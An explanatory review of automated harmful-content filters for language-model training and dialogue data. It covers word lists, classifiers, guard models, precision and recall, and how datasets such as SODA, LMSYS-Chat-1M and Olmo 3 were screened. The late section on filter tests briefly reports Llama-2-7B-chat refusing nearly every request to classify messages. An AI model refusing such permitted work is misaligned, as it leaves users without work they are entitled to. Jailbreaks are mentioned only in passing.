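# Automated harmful-content filtering of dialogue and training data: accuracy, over-removal and bias

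## What is a harmful-content filter, and how is its accuracy measured?

A harmful-content filter is an automatic rule or model that marks text as harmful so that a developer can remove it from a dataset. Language model developers run these filters on text before training on it. The input may be a web page, a sentence or a dialogue turn, which is one message by one speaker. The output is a verdict, and a verdict of "harmful" is called a flag. Many filters also assign a harm category, such as hate, violence, self-harm or sexual content.

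A language model first learns from pretraining data, a very large body of general text, mostly from the web. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual order for cleaning this text as quality filtering, then removal of duplicates, then toxicity filtering. The model then learns from fine-tuning data, a much smaller set of examples, often dialogues, that shapes how it behaves with users. Some of these dialogues are records of people talking to a chatbot, and others are written entirely by a model playing both speakers. Developers can screen both kinds with the same tools.

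Developers usually filter training data because a model trained on abuse may produce abuse. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on an open pretraining corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, gives this reason. A company that runs its model on its own servers can also screen the replies before users see them. A developer who publishes the model's weights can't rely on such screening, because anyone can run a copy without it. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, argue that safety work on open models must therefore start with the data. Practice varies. According to *Dolma*, OpenAI removed erotic and other policy-violating documents from GPT-4's pretraining data, while Meta seems to have left toxic text in Llama 2's and dealt with the problem in later training.

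### Word lists and small classifiers

The simplest filter is a word list. A program splits the text into words, compares each one with the list, and flags the text if any of them matches, whatever the context. C4, a web corpus used to train Google's T5 and several later models, excludes every document that contained an entry from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words". A less strict version flags a document only when listed words make up a large share of it.

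Both versions ignore how a word is used in its sentence. Arnett and colleagues repeatedly found "bitch" in a collection of historical newspapers, where it always meant a female dog or other animal. Lists also miss abuse written in ordinary words, though how much they miss is hard to measure. In *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a list of toxic terms flagged 0.01% of C4's documents, while a trained classifier flagged 5.75%. The gap is not a clean measure of what the list missed, because documents containing listed words had already been removed from C4 and some of the classifier's flags must be wrong.

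A small n-gram classifier learns which words matter from examples that people have labelled. The common choice is fastText, which *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016) introduced. The program cuts the text into words and short runs of neighbouring words (n-grams). Each of these has a vector, a row of numbers that training has adjusted. The program averages the vectors, weights the average and squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1. With two possible labels this comes to

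$$s = \sigma\left(w \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\right)$$

where the $v_i$ are the vectors of the $N$ words and n-grams, $w$ is a set of learned weights and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The method is fast enough for billions of web pages. The price is that averaging discards word order, except for the little that the n-grams preserve. The word "kill" contributes the same vector to a threat and to a question about how to kill a stuck computer process, and only the n-grams around it can separate the two.

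The *Dolma* filters show how training data determines what such a classifier counts as harmful. Dolma's builders used Jigsaw Toxic Comments, a public set of forum comments with tags such as "toxic", "threat", "insult", "obscene" and "identity hate". They trained one fastText model to detect "hate" and another to detect "NSFW" (not safe for work) text. For the hate model, they counted every tagged comment as hate unless its only tag was "obscene", so a plain insult counted as hate. They then ran both models on each sentence of web text and deleted the sentences that scored above a threshold. This crude method produces odd results. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, report that the Dolma classifier flagged a sentence about scraping a wart to look at the blood clots inside, although two word lists and a larger classifier did not.

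### Transformer classifiers and guard models

A transformer toxicity classifier keeps the context that fastText loses by averaging word vectors. The transformer is the network design behind today's language models. Each of its layers recomputes every word's vector using the words around it, so "kill" beside "process" gets a different vector from "kill" beside "you". A final layer turns the result into a score. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) trains DeBERTaV3, a general-purpose transformer, for one pass over 320,000 comments from two Jigsaw datasets to estimate the probability that a text is toxic. Detoxify, an open-source package, works in much the same way.

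Perspective is a scoring service that Google's Jigsaw unit built for comment sections and is now closing down. *Data, Data Everywhere* tested its classifier by how well the scores correlated with Perspective's on 50,000 web documents, so it judged one filter against another. Perspective counts a comment as toxic if it is so rude or unreasonable that other people would probably leave the conversation. That definition suits a newspaper's comment page but fits chatbot dialogues less well, since a request for bomb-making instructions can be polite.

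A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts, replies or whole conversations under a written list of harm categories, which is included in its input. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built one from a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters. Its input has four parts: an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, a numbered list of categories with a description of what each one forbids and allows, the conversation, and the required format of the answer. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, after "unsafe", the numbers of the violated categories. In the paper's illustration, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The model labels the question safe and the reply unsafe, under criminal planning. A developer who wants a score instead of a word can use the probability that the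 model assigned to its first output token.

Google's ShieldGemma asks about one harm at a time. The input contains the text and a single policy, for instance the one on hate speech, and the model must begin its answer with "Yes" or "No". In the setting that *ShieldGemma* (2024) uses for its tests, the score is

$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

and the developer repeats the question for each policy. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a third label. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines "controversial" text as text whose harmfulness depends on context or on which application is asking. To find examples, the Qwen team trained some models to lean strict and others to lean loose, and applied the label wherever the two kinds gave conflicting verdicts. The answer arrives as ordinary text, so a small program has to extract the label, the category and a note on whether the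 reply was a refusal; *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic, does this by pattern matching. The developer then chooses between a strict mode, in which "controversial" counts as unsafe, and a loose mode, in which it counts as safe.

### From category scores to one flag

Most filters of the last two kinds give several scores, but a dataset builder needs a single decision to keep or remove each text. OpenAI's moderation model shows the usual way to turn scores into a decision. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) replaced the final layer of a small GPT model with eight "heads", small networks that each output a score for one category. Five covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three covered the most severe forms: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely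 graphic violence.

The present successor, omni-moderation-latest, has thirteen categories. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide for developers, prints a full result for a frame from a war film. Violence scores 0.86 and carries a flag, graphic violence scores 0.38 and doesn't, and eleven other scores lie close to zero. The overall field "flagged" is true. OpenAI's *Moderations*, the technical reference, defines that field as whether any of the categories has a flag. In symbols, with a score $s_c$ and a threshold $\tau_c$ for each category $c$:

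$$\text{flag}(x) = 1 \quad \text{if } s_c(x) > \tau_c \text{ for at least one } c$$

If all categories share one threshold, this is the same as comparing the highest score with that threshold. Inan et al. and *ShieldGemma* both use the highest score as the overall score.

Under the any-category rule, each extra category is another chance to flag a harmless text. If each of thirteen categories wrongly flags only 0.3% of harmless texts, and these errors are independent, the overall rule flags about 3.8% of harmless texts. Real errors overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but adding a category never reduces the number of flags.

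OpenAI's moderation response doesn't state the thresholds, as a developer complained in *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on the company's forum. OpenAI warns that developers who set their own cut-offs on the raw scores may need to recalibrate them, because it keeps upgrading the underlying model. The guide also notes that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful thing it refuses. It advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, so deleting every flagged item from a dataset goes further than the guide recommends.

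### Counting the errors

Compare a filter's verdicts with a set of reference labels and each text falls into one of four groups. A harmful text may get a flag (a correct flag) or not (a miss). A harmless text may get a flag (a false flag) or not (a correct pass). The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{correct flags} + \text{misses}}$$

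$$\text{false-flag rate} = \frac{\text{false flags}}{\text{false flags} + \text{correct passes}}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{correct flags} + \text{false flags}}$$

Recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter catches, and the miss rate is one minus recall. The false-flag rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. Many papers report only F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, so readers can't tell which of the two is low.

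The false-flag rate is the share of harmless turns that a filter flags, though people often misread it as the share of flags that are wrong. In a dataset of 1,000,000 turns of which 2% are harmful, a filter with a recall of 80% and a false-flag rate of 3% would catch 16,000 of the 20,000 harmful turns and miss 4,000. It would also flag 29,400 of the 980,000 harmless turns. Only 16,000 of the 45,400 flagged turns would be harmful, a precision of about 35%. If the developer removes every flagged turn, nearly two thirds of the removed turns will be harmless, but the harmful share of the remaining data will fall from 2% to about 0.4%.

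The low precision comes from the base rate, the share of harmful text in the data. With base rate $b$, recall $R$ and false-flag rate $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{bR}{bR + (1-b)f}$$

and a small $b$ lets the second term of the denominator dominate. Small values are normal. When Markov and colleagues drew random samples from OpenAI's traffic, only 3.4% had any undesired label, and self-harm appeared in 0.09%. Run the same filter for self-harm alone at that rate and precision falls to about 2%. Test sets look very different: 48% of the prompts in the dataset that Inan and colleagues collected violate some category. On a test set like that, the same filter would show a precision of 96%. A precision figure from a benchmark therefore says little about a real collection of dialogues unless the two have similar base rates. Recall and the false-flag rate carry over better, provided the texts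 themselves are of a similar kind.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is an even worse guide. The filter in the example is correct on about 96.7% of the turns, while one that never flags anything would be correct on about 98%. Markov and colleagues ran into this problem when they audited their human labellers, and switched from overall agreement to F1 on samples rich in undesired text.

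A developer can change these numbers by moving the threshold, the score above which the filter flags a text. Lowering it catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text, and raising it does the reverse. The table uses the same million turns as the example. The rates in its first and last rows are invented but plausible.

| Threshold | Recall | False-flag rate | Harmful turns caught | Harmful turns missed | Harmless turns flagged | Precision |
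|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 95% | 10% | 19,000 | 1,000 | 98,000 | 16% |
| As above | 80% | 3% | 16,000 | 4,000 | 29,400 | 35% |
| Higher | 60% | 0.5% | 12,000 | 8,000 | 4,900 | 71% |

Going from the middle row to the first removes another 3,000 harmful turns and another 68,600 harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage one harmful turn does in training and how scarce good dialogue is, and the filter measures neither. In *Dolma*, a threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the web text, and a threshold of 0.0004 removed between 29.1% and 34.9%. The builders chose the higher threshold because they needed the text, although small test models had generally done better with the lower one.

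Researchers can compare filters without choosing a threshold by plotting precision against recall at every threshold and measuring the area under the curve (AUPRC), where 1 is perfect. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports an AUPRC for each category, ranging from 0.950 for sexual content to 0.637 for threatening harassment. A filter can therefore be much better at detecting some harms than others, though AUPRC also depends on how common each harm is in the test set.

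### Harmful according to whom

Using any of these formulas requires knowing which texts are harmful, and no instrument measures that. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) defines moderation as a function $f_p(x)$ that equals 1 if the text $x$ is harmful under a target policy $p$. If the policy changes, a correct flag can become a false one even though the text and the filter stay the same.

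For example, under the policy in *Llama Guard*, when someone hints at an intent to harm themselves, any reply that doesn't link to health resources is inappropriate, even if it is entirely supportive. The self-harm category in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* covers text that advocates self-harm, directly encourages it or details methods, so a supportive reply without a link would violate only the *Llama Guard* policy. To make Llama Guard judge only by the list of categories it was given, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated categories from the list in some training examples and changed the labels to "safe". *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a filter that lets users set the categories and threshold for each call.

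The definition of "harmful" has a large effect on measured accuracy. The Qwen team tested its eight-billion-parameter guard model on two public sets of labelled prompts, in a strict mode that counts "controversial" prompts as harmful and a loose mode that doesn't. On OpenAI's test set, the model scored an F1 of 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. On Aegis, which has stricter labels, it scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. An older comparison shows the same pattern. Markov and colleagues' model was better than Perspective at detecting hate on their own test set, with an AUPRC of 0.80 against 0.69, but worse at detecting toxicity in Jigsaw's comments, with 0.93 against 0.98. This didn't surprise them, since each system did best on labels that followed its own definitions.

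People can disagree about how to label a text even when they follow the same policy. Markov and colleagues call the boundaries between their categories "inherently subjective" and held regular sessions to make labelling more consistent. For *ShieldGemma*, three raters judged each text and the majority decided its label, so the test set treats a two-to-one decision the same as a unanimous one.

Stranisci and colleagues asked two annotators whether they would remove each of 500 web sentences, instead of asking whether it was toxic. The annotators agreed on 85% of the sentences. Most of that agreement was on sentences to keep, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.46. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text that pretraining filters had flagged. This figure doesn't estimate the filters' error rate on the web at large,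 because the sample deliberately over-represented sentences on which filters and guard models disagreed, and there were only two annotators, both linguistics students.

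## How are conversation datasets screened?

A developer screening web text can delete a harmful sentence and keep the rest of the page, as Dolma's builders did. Conversations are harder to trim because each turn answers the one before it. The developer must decide how much text to score at once (one message, a question with its reply, or the whole dialogue) and how much to remove when the filter flags something. Published pipelines differ a lot on both points. Some remove nothing, and one uses its filters to collect toxic turns.

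### SODA: removing whole dialogues

SODA (Kim, Hessel and colleagues, 2022) is a set of about 1.5 million everyday English conversations, all written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The process started with a database of commonsense facts about social life. Each fact links two events, for example that a person has to take a first step before moving closer to a goal. A template turned the fact into a sentence about a named person, and GPT-3.5 expanded the sentence into a story of two or three sentences, then wrote a conversation to fit the story. In the paper's main example, an athlete called Madeleine talks to her coach about her training. No chatbot users took part, so anything harmful had to come from the model or the original facts.

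This procedure produced 2.2 million conversations, which then went through seven filters.

| Reason for removal | Share removed |
|---|---|
| Malformed text, such as repetition or missing speaker names | 6.3% |
| Fewer than four or more than twenty turns | 5.7% |
| More than two speakers | 11.3% |
| A speaker that isn't human, such as a dog or a broomstick | 5.6% |
| Canary label "needs intervention" | 4.3% |
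| Rewire score above 0.5 for violence, hate or sexually explicit content | about 1% |
| The event in the original fact is missing | about 5% |

After all the filtering steps, 1,486,896 of SODA's conversations (68.9%) remained. Safety filtering accounts for only a small part of the loss. The Canary and Rewire steps, the only ones that concern harm, together removed about 5%, while the rule against a third speaker alone removed more than twice as much.

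The shares in the table add up to about 39%, but only 31.1% of the conversations were removed. Each figure is most likely a share of the conversations that reached that step, since compounding the figures gives a loss of about 33%, which is close to 31.1%. Canary removed between about 70,000 conversations (if its 4.3% refers to those left by then) and 95,000 (if it refers to the original 2.2 million).

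SODA screened its conversations with Rewire, a commercial web service for detecting toxic text, and with Canary, a less obvious choice. It followed the usual rule of removing a conversation if Rewire flagged it in any category. Both filters removed whole conversations, including the turns that had no problem. Conversations in the finished dataset average 7.6 turns.

Kim and colleagues tested the GPT-3.5 classifier they used for the last filtering step against human judgement. Three annotators checked 100 conversations for the original fact, and the classifier was right in 97% of the cases where it answered "yes". The account of the filtering includes no such test for Canary or Rewire, and the removal figures alone don't show whether those two filters worked well.

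### What Canary learned to detect

Canary comes from *ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier project by several of the same people. The team wanted to teach chatbots to push back politely when a user says something unethical or dangerous. Chatbots of the time tended to agree with such remarks or dodge them with a stock line about changing the subject. The team needed example dialogues with a badly behaved speaker, but didn't want to ask people to write that speaker's lines.

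ProsocialDialog is a set of 58,137 dialogues built from short descriptions of bad behaviour in three existing datasets, such as a person not getting treatment for a sick child. GPT-3 turned each description into an opening remark, added a question from the other speaker, and wrote the first speaker's answer. Crowdworkers corrected these drafts and wrote a constructive reply, usually based on a short social rule called a rule of thumb. GPT-3 and the crowdworkers then continued each dialogue for up to six turns.

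Three annotators then each chose one of three labels for what the GPT-3 speaker had said. "Casual" covers ordinary talk. "Needs caution" covers potentially rude, biased, unethical or toxic remarks that the other speaker should answer with care. "Needs intervention" covers situations where a reply isn't enough and a person should act, such as a medical problem or imminent danger. Because annotators often disagreed, the final data splits "needs caution" into three levels of certainty, making five labels in all. Agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

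These labels describe what a chatbot should do next. The team chose this design because, they argued, marking the text itself as unsafe can end up flagging any discussion of a minority identity and shutting people out of the conversation.

Canary is a T5 language model trained on these labels. It reads the dialogue so far and writes a label, followed by a rule of thumb if the label isn't "casual". In one training example, the output is the caution label and the rule that it is wrong to call 911 just for fun. The three trained versions matched the human labels on 73.1% to 77.1% of the test contexts. These overall accuracy figures don't measure how often Canary wrongly outputs "needs intervention", the only error that removes a harmless dialogue from SODA. According to the paper, though, the model sometimes gives casual contexts a caution or intervention label.

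SODA uses the "needs intervention" label to find and delete "dangerous and harmful contents", whereas a live chatbot would use it as a signal to bring in a person or tell the user to call the emergency services. SODA notes that the label usually marks crimes and emergencies, so this filter could well remove a conversation in which a woman has chest pains and her neighbour calls an ambulance, even though neither speaker does anything wrong.

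Removing dialogues about emergencies could be justified, since a small chatbot trained on thousands of friendly chats about them might answer a real one in the same chatty way. But the SODA paper doesn't make this argument, and the rule removes good examples of how to respond along with bad ones. A dialogue is removed even if it ends well. The annotators were instructed that a chatbot's replies can't resolve a situation that needs human intervention, and in the ProsocialDialog data no context with that label ever returns to "casual". A "needs caution" context sometimes does, when the speaker accepts the criticism and promises to behave.

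The SODA rule also leaves a lot in, because Canary removed only conversations it labelled "needs intervention" and let through those it labelled "needs caution". A conversation in which a character boasts about cheating on a partner stays in SODA unless Rewire flags it, and Rewire scored only violence, hate and sexual content. Together, the two filters are strict about emergencies and lenient about ordinary bad behaviour. That policy is defensible for a dataset about social life, but few readers would guess it from the term "safety filtering".

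### LMSYS-Chat-1M: labelling and keeping

Conversations with real users contain material that GPT-3.5 would seldom write unprompted. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a dataset of a million conversations between visitors to a free website and 25 language models, recorded from April to August 2023. They tried to remove conversations containing personal information, but kept the unsafe ones so that researchers could study them. They also attached the output of OpenAI's moderation model to every message.

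The team counted a conversation as unsafe if the model flagged any message in it. For a conversation with $T$ messages $x_1, \dots, x_T$,

$$\text{flag}(x_1, \dots, x_T) = 1 \quad \text{if } \text{flag}(x_t) = 1 \text{ for at least one } t$$

Together with the any-category rule, this means one high score marks the whole conversation, no matter who wrote the message or how the other person or model replied.

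By this rule 54,427 conversations were unsafe, or about 5%. Sexual content accounted for most of them:

| Category | Conversations with a flag | Share of the unsafe conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 33,968 | 62% |
| Harassment | 21,167 | 39% |
| Violence | 9,499 | 17% |
| Hate | 3,591 | 7% |
| Self-harm | 863 | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a conversation can fall into several categories. Zheng and colleagues warn that the moderation model's recall may be low, so they expect the dataset to contain more harmful conversations than the 5% it flagged.

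The share of flagged conversations also varied widely by model. Users sent a flagged message in 7,083 of the 31,111 conversations (23%) with Vicuna-33B, an open model without much safety training, but in only 175 of 7,578 (2%) with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Some of the gap may come from people repeatedly sending near-identical prompts, since the counts include duplicates. A developer who wanted only the Vicuna-33B conversations and discarded every flagged one would lose nearly a quarter of them, compared with about a twentieth across all models.

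Because each message is labeled separately, people who use the data can also check whether the user or the model triggered a flag. With Llama-2-13B-chat, 831 conversations contain a flagged user message and only 53 contain a flagged reply, so at least 778 conversations have a flagged user message but no flagged reply. Many of the replies in these conversations are presumably refusals, which a developer might want a new model to learn. With Vicuna-13B the numbers are 15,925 and 13,463, so the replies were often flagged too.

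Because the LMSYS team kept the unsafe conversations, it could use them to train a moderation model and to build a small test of how well models resist attempts to get around their safety training. It trained the moderation model on the 1,000 highest-ranked flagged messages in each of the five categories, plus 1,000 normal messages.

One team may label conversations as toxic only for information, and another may then use those labels to decide what to delete. The public version of WildChat-4.8M, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models, omits 1.54 million conversations labelled toxic and keeps 3.20 million, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (2026), Gul, Laban and colleagues used only the non-toxic conversations to train a model that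 imitates human users. Their simulator will have learned from few abusive users, though the full collection contains many.

### Word lists: one more vote, or the only one

Filters can also be used to find toxic text for training instead of removing it. The organisers of the tenth Dialogue System Technology Challenge (DSTC10), a 2021 research competition, wanted participants to build chatbots that respond politely to abuse. For training, they needed pairs of turns in which the first is toxic and the reply isn't. To find them, they ran a commercial Microsoft classifier over film scripts, Twitter exchanges and Reddit threads, then checked the results against a list of 320 common English swear words compiled from Wiktionary, Hatebase and other sites (Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues, 2021, *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems*). A first turn counted as toxic only if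 both the classifier and the list flagged it. The organisers also used the list to catch toxic replies that the classifier had missed.

Requiring agreement has the opposite effect to SODA's rule, under which either filter could remove a dialogue. Suppose one filter has recall $R_1$ and false-flag rate $f_1$, the other has $R_2$ and $f_2$, and their errors are independent. If both must flag a text,

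$$R = R_1 R_2, \qquad f = f_1 f_2$$

and if one flag is enough,

$$R = 1 - (1-R_1)(1-R_2), \qquad f = 1 - (1-f_1)(1-f_2)$$

The earlier example had a million turns, 2% of them harmful, and a classifier with 80% recall and a 3% false-flag rate. We can add a word list with an invented recall of 50% and false-flag rate of 1%.

| Rule | Harmful turns caught | Harmless turns flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
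| Classifier alone | 16,000 | 29,400 | 35% |
| Either filter flags | 18,000 | 38,906 | 32% |
| Both filters flag | 8,000 | 294 | 96% |

Real classifiers and word lists both flag swear words, so their errors overlap and the true precision of the "both" rule would be lower, though the direction of the effect would be the same. The rule suits someone who is collecting examples of abuse and can accept missing most of them. A developer who used it to remove harmful content from a dataset would leave 12,000 harmful turns in it.

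The DSTC10 organisers ended up with about 162,000 pairs, unevenly spread across sources. Twitter supplied 105,900 pairs from 754,500 turns (one for every seven), while one of the film collections supplied 5,900 from 512,000 (one for every 87). Nearly every toxic turn must contain a listed swear word, so the dataset lacks threats and insults in clean language. This matters less here because Zhang and colleagues defined toxicity by words and expressions that are common in offensive speech, whether or not the speaker means to offend.

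The answers were harder to select. Seven annotators in the United States, Europe and Asia sorted 1,290 of them by whether a company's chatbot could reasonably say them. Their agreement was 0.1 on Fleiss' kappa, barely above chance, which the organisers attributed to cultural differences. In a later comparison, annotators marked 7.8% of the original human answers as toxic or likely to encourage the user's bad behaviour, even though those answers had passed both filters.

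Wang, Ke and colleagues (2020), in *A Large-Scale Chinese Short-Text Conversation Dataset*, collected 79 million conversations from the social network Weibo and removed any that contained a blacklisted word. The blacklists covered swear words, "sensitive words" and dialect, but also personal names, emoji and special topics (the paper's example is the antibiotic levofloxacin). A classifier trained on 100,000 hand-labelled conversations then looked for other faults, such as replies that made no sense. After this screening, 6.8 million conversations remained, less than 9% of the total.

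The paper doesn't break this loss down by reason, so readers can't tell how many dialogues were removed for abuse. In the blacklist step, an insult, a regional expression and the name of a medicine all had the same effect. Wang and colleagues seem to have chosen such a harsh rule because they had 79 million conversations, enough to discard nine in ten and still have one of the largest Chinese dialogue sets of its time.

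### Screening in current post-training data

In post-training, the usual name for everything after pretraining, developers now fine-tune their models on mixtures of many datasets. Real conversations make up a small part of these mixtures, and stronger models write most of the answers. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, complain that descriptions of how these mixtures were made tend to be vague. They examined two of the largest open mixtures: the Tülu 3 mixture from the Allen Institute for AI, with 940,000 examples, and SmolTalk, made for small chat models, with about 1.1 million.

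In their summary of how Tülu 3 and SmolTalk were made, Djuhera and colleagues mention quality filters and the removal of test questions, but not a harm classifier. So they ran one themselves, Llama Guard 2, a successor to the guard model of Inan and colleagues. It labelled 97% of Tülu 3 and 99% of SmolTalk as safe. The safety labels were almost unrelated to the quality of the examples, and Djuhera and colleagues ignored them when they selected the best examples from both sets for a new mixture. They published the labels with the data, as the LMSYS team had done.

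The 3% in Tülu 3 may be intentional rather than a failure of screening. Post-training mixtures include harmful requests so that the model can learn to refuse them. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a later Allen Institute release, the fine-tuning set for the reasoning version of the model includes about 90,000 prompts from three safety datasets, or 4% of the set. A filter that deleted every harmful prompt would delete much of the safety training data.

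The Olmo team treats ordinary chat differently. For WildChat conversations it removes prompts or responses that carry an "unsafe" tag in the dataset's own metadata. The team didn't run a new classifier for this step, so whatever filters and thresholds WildChat's makers chose also decide what Olmo 3 learns from. The filtering statistics for the two WildChat portions and the three safety datasets look like this:

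| Prompts | Before filtering | Removed by "domain filtering" | After all filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, portion used for Tülu 3 | 57,407 | 14.57% | 45,917 |
| WildChat, new portion | 74,997 | 48.09% | 36,417 |
| WildGuard (safety) | 38,794 | none | 38,315 |
| WildJailbreak (safety) | 41,420 | none | 41,100 |
| CoCoNot (safety) | 10,460 | none | 10,227 |

The unsafe tags belong to the "domain filtering" step. The 48% includes more than unsafe prompts, because the team also removed or reduced WildChat topics that were not useful to the model, such as requests for images and bare greetings. The older portion had already gone through Tülu 3's selection, which may explain why it lost so much less. The statistics don't separate the reasons for removal, so the true share of unsafe prompts could be anywhere below these figures. *Olmo 3* links to the filtering program, so a reader with the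 original data could work out the true share.

The team took only the prompts from WildChat and had another model, DeepSeek R1, write new answers with reasoning. If an unsafe tag on an old reply also removes its prompt, the pipeline can needlessly discard harmless questions because of answers the team was going to replace. It is unclear how often this happened, because the paper doesn't give separate counts for tags on prompts and tags on replies.

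For a later training stage, in which each of the model's answers is scored, *Olmo 3* uses the public WildChat-4.8M dataset, from which toxic conversations had already been removed. The team still found a great deal of role-play. Four characters from a single video game each appeared in roughly 1,000 of 57,819 samples, so the team cut every character to ten mentions to increase variety. A filter for sexual content might have removed some of the same role-play, and readers couldn't tell from the final dataset alone whether it had been removed for variety or for sexual content.

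*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes how NVIDIA, the chip company, makes safety examples for its model of that name, screening the responses rather than the requests. First, a written chain of reasoning explains why a request may be unsafe and what limits the response should respect. Responses are then generated to fit that reasoning, and the team drops every one that a content-moderation classifier flags. The examples are meant to contain dangerous requests, so flagging the requests would not show whether an example is good. Checking the responses guards against cases where the model reasons that it should refuse but then helps anyway.

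This only works because the developer can generate another answer. If a flagged reply in a recorded real conversation were replaced, the next user message would refer to something that was never said. Perhaps for that reason, none of these pipelines removes a single flagged turn from a longer dialogue and keeps the rest.

| Policy | Dataset | What triggers it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the dialogue | SODA | Canary label "needs intervention", or a Rewire score above 0.5 in any of three categories | Removed 4.3% and about 1% |
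| Discard the dialogue | Chinese Weibo conversations | Any word on a blacklist | 79 million cut to 6.8 million by all filters together |
| Discard the dialogue | WildChat-4.8M, public version | A toxic label | Removed 1.54 million of 4.74 million |
| Discard the prompt or response | WildChat prompts in Olmo 3 | An "unsafe" tag in WildChat's metadata | Removed at most 14.57% and 48.09% of two portions |
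| Discard the response | Safety examples for Nemotron 3 Super | A content-moderation classifier flags the response | Only unflagged responses remain |
| Select the pair of turns | DSTC10 | Classifier and swear list both flag the first turn, and the answer passes | About 162,000 pairs collected |
| Keep and label | LMSYS-Chat-1M | OpenAI's moderation model flags any message | 5% labelled unsafe |
| Keep and label | Tülu 3 and SmolTalk, annotated versions | Llama Guard 2 verdict | 97% and 99% labelled safe |

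## How often are the filters wrong about dialogue?

Error rates have to come from tests on labelled dialogue, because removal counts such as SODA's don't show how many removals were mistakes. Filters missed a large share of the harmful text in most of these tests. The share of harmless text they wrongly flagged varied much more, from none to most of it.

### Comment classifiers on chatbot prompts

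In 2023 most toxicity classifiers had been trained on social media posts and online comments. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they also work on messages to a chatbot. The test set has 10,166 English opening messages from the public demo of the Vicuna chatbot. Four researchers labelled 5,634 of them. To save work, the team counted most of the rest as harmless because their toxicity scores from Perspective were below about 0.04. In a trial on 720 messages, this shortcut missed one of 48 toxic messages.

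About 7.2% of the messages were toxic, and many of those were polite. For example, one user asked for a ranking of races by IQ and said thanks. About 1.8% of the messages, possibly including some of the toxic ones, were jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. Jailbreaks often use a long role-play set-up with no offensive words.

| Filter | Recall | Precision | Implied false-flag rate |
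|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 2.7% | 90.9% | 0.02% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 11.7% | 84.3% | 0.2% |
| ToxDectRoBERTa | 22.4% | 75.9% | 0.6% |
| HateBERT | 77.3% | 6.3% | 89% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two, assuming that 7.2% of the messages in the test half of the data were also toxic. Three of the filters almost never flagged a harmless message, but they missed more than three quarters of the toxic ones. HateBERT had by far the best recall, but it's useless here because it flagged harmless messages more often than toxic ones. The labelling shortcut probably favoured Perspective, because a toxic message with a very low Perspective score would usually be labelled harmless and so wouldn't count as a miss.

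Lin and colleagues then trained the same small transformer, RoBERTa, on different datasets, which separates the effect of the training text from that of the network. It caught 19.0% of the toxic messages when trained on Jigsaw's comments, 46.7% when trained on ConvAbuse (a collection of abuse aimed at earlier chatbots), and 68.7%, at a precision of 75.9%, when trained on the other half of ToxicChat. Combining the older datasets gave only 37.2%, less than ConvAbuse alone. The ToxicChat version had an advantage, though, because its training and test messages came from the same website and the same labellers.

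Zheng and colleagues built a smaller and deliberately harder test from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They picked 110 messages that version 005 of OpenAI's moderation model had not flagged and labelled them by hand. The set has about 20 messages for each of five harm categories and 25 harmless ones. They scored the filters by micro-F1, which pools the counts from all categories before computing F1.

GPT-4, working only from a written description of the categories, scored 0.71. OpenAI's next version, 006, scored 0.36, partly because the test consists of messages the previous version hadn't flagged. Its score shows how well the update corrected old mistakes, but is a poor guide to errors on ordinary traffic. The open model Vicuna-7B scored 0.35 before the team trained it on flagged messages and 0.65 afterwards. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 0.00 because it refused nearly every request to classify a message.

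### Guard models and general models since 2025

Guard models do much better on ToxicChat than the 2023 filters did. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a guard model from the company Astroware AI, compares several by F1. Llama Guard 4 scores 51.3, the largest Qwen3Guard 68.9 and ShieldGemma 72.9, against 20.6 for OpenAI's model in the original test. The report lists scores of 83.5 and 84.5 for the two versions of HaloGuard. Both versions still scored lower on ToxicChat than on any of the other six test sets. They scored 100 on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly dangerous prompts.

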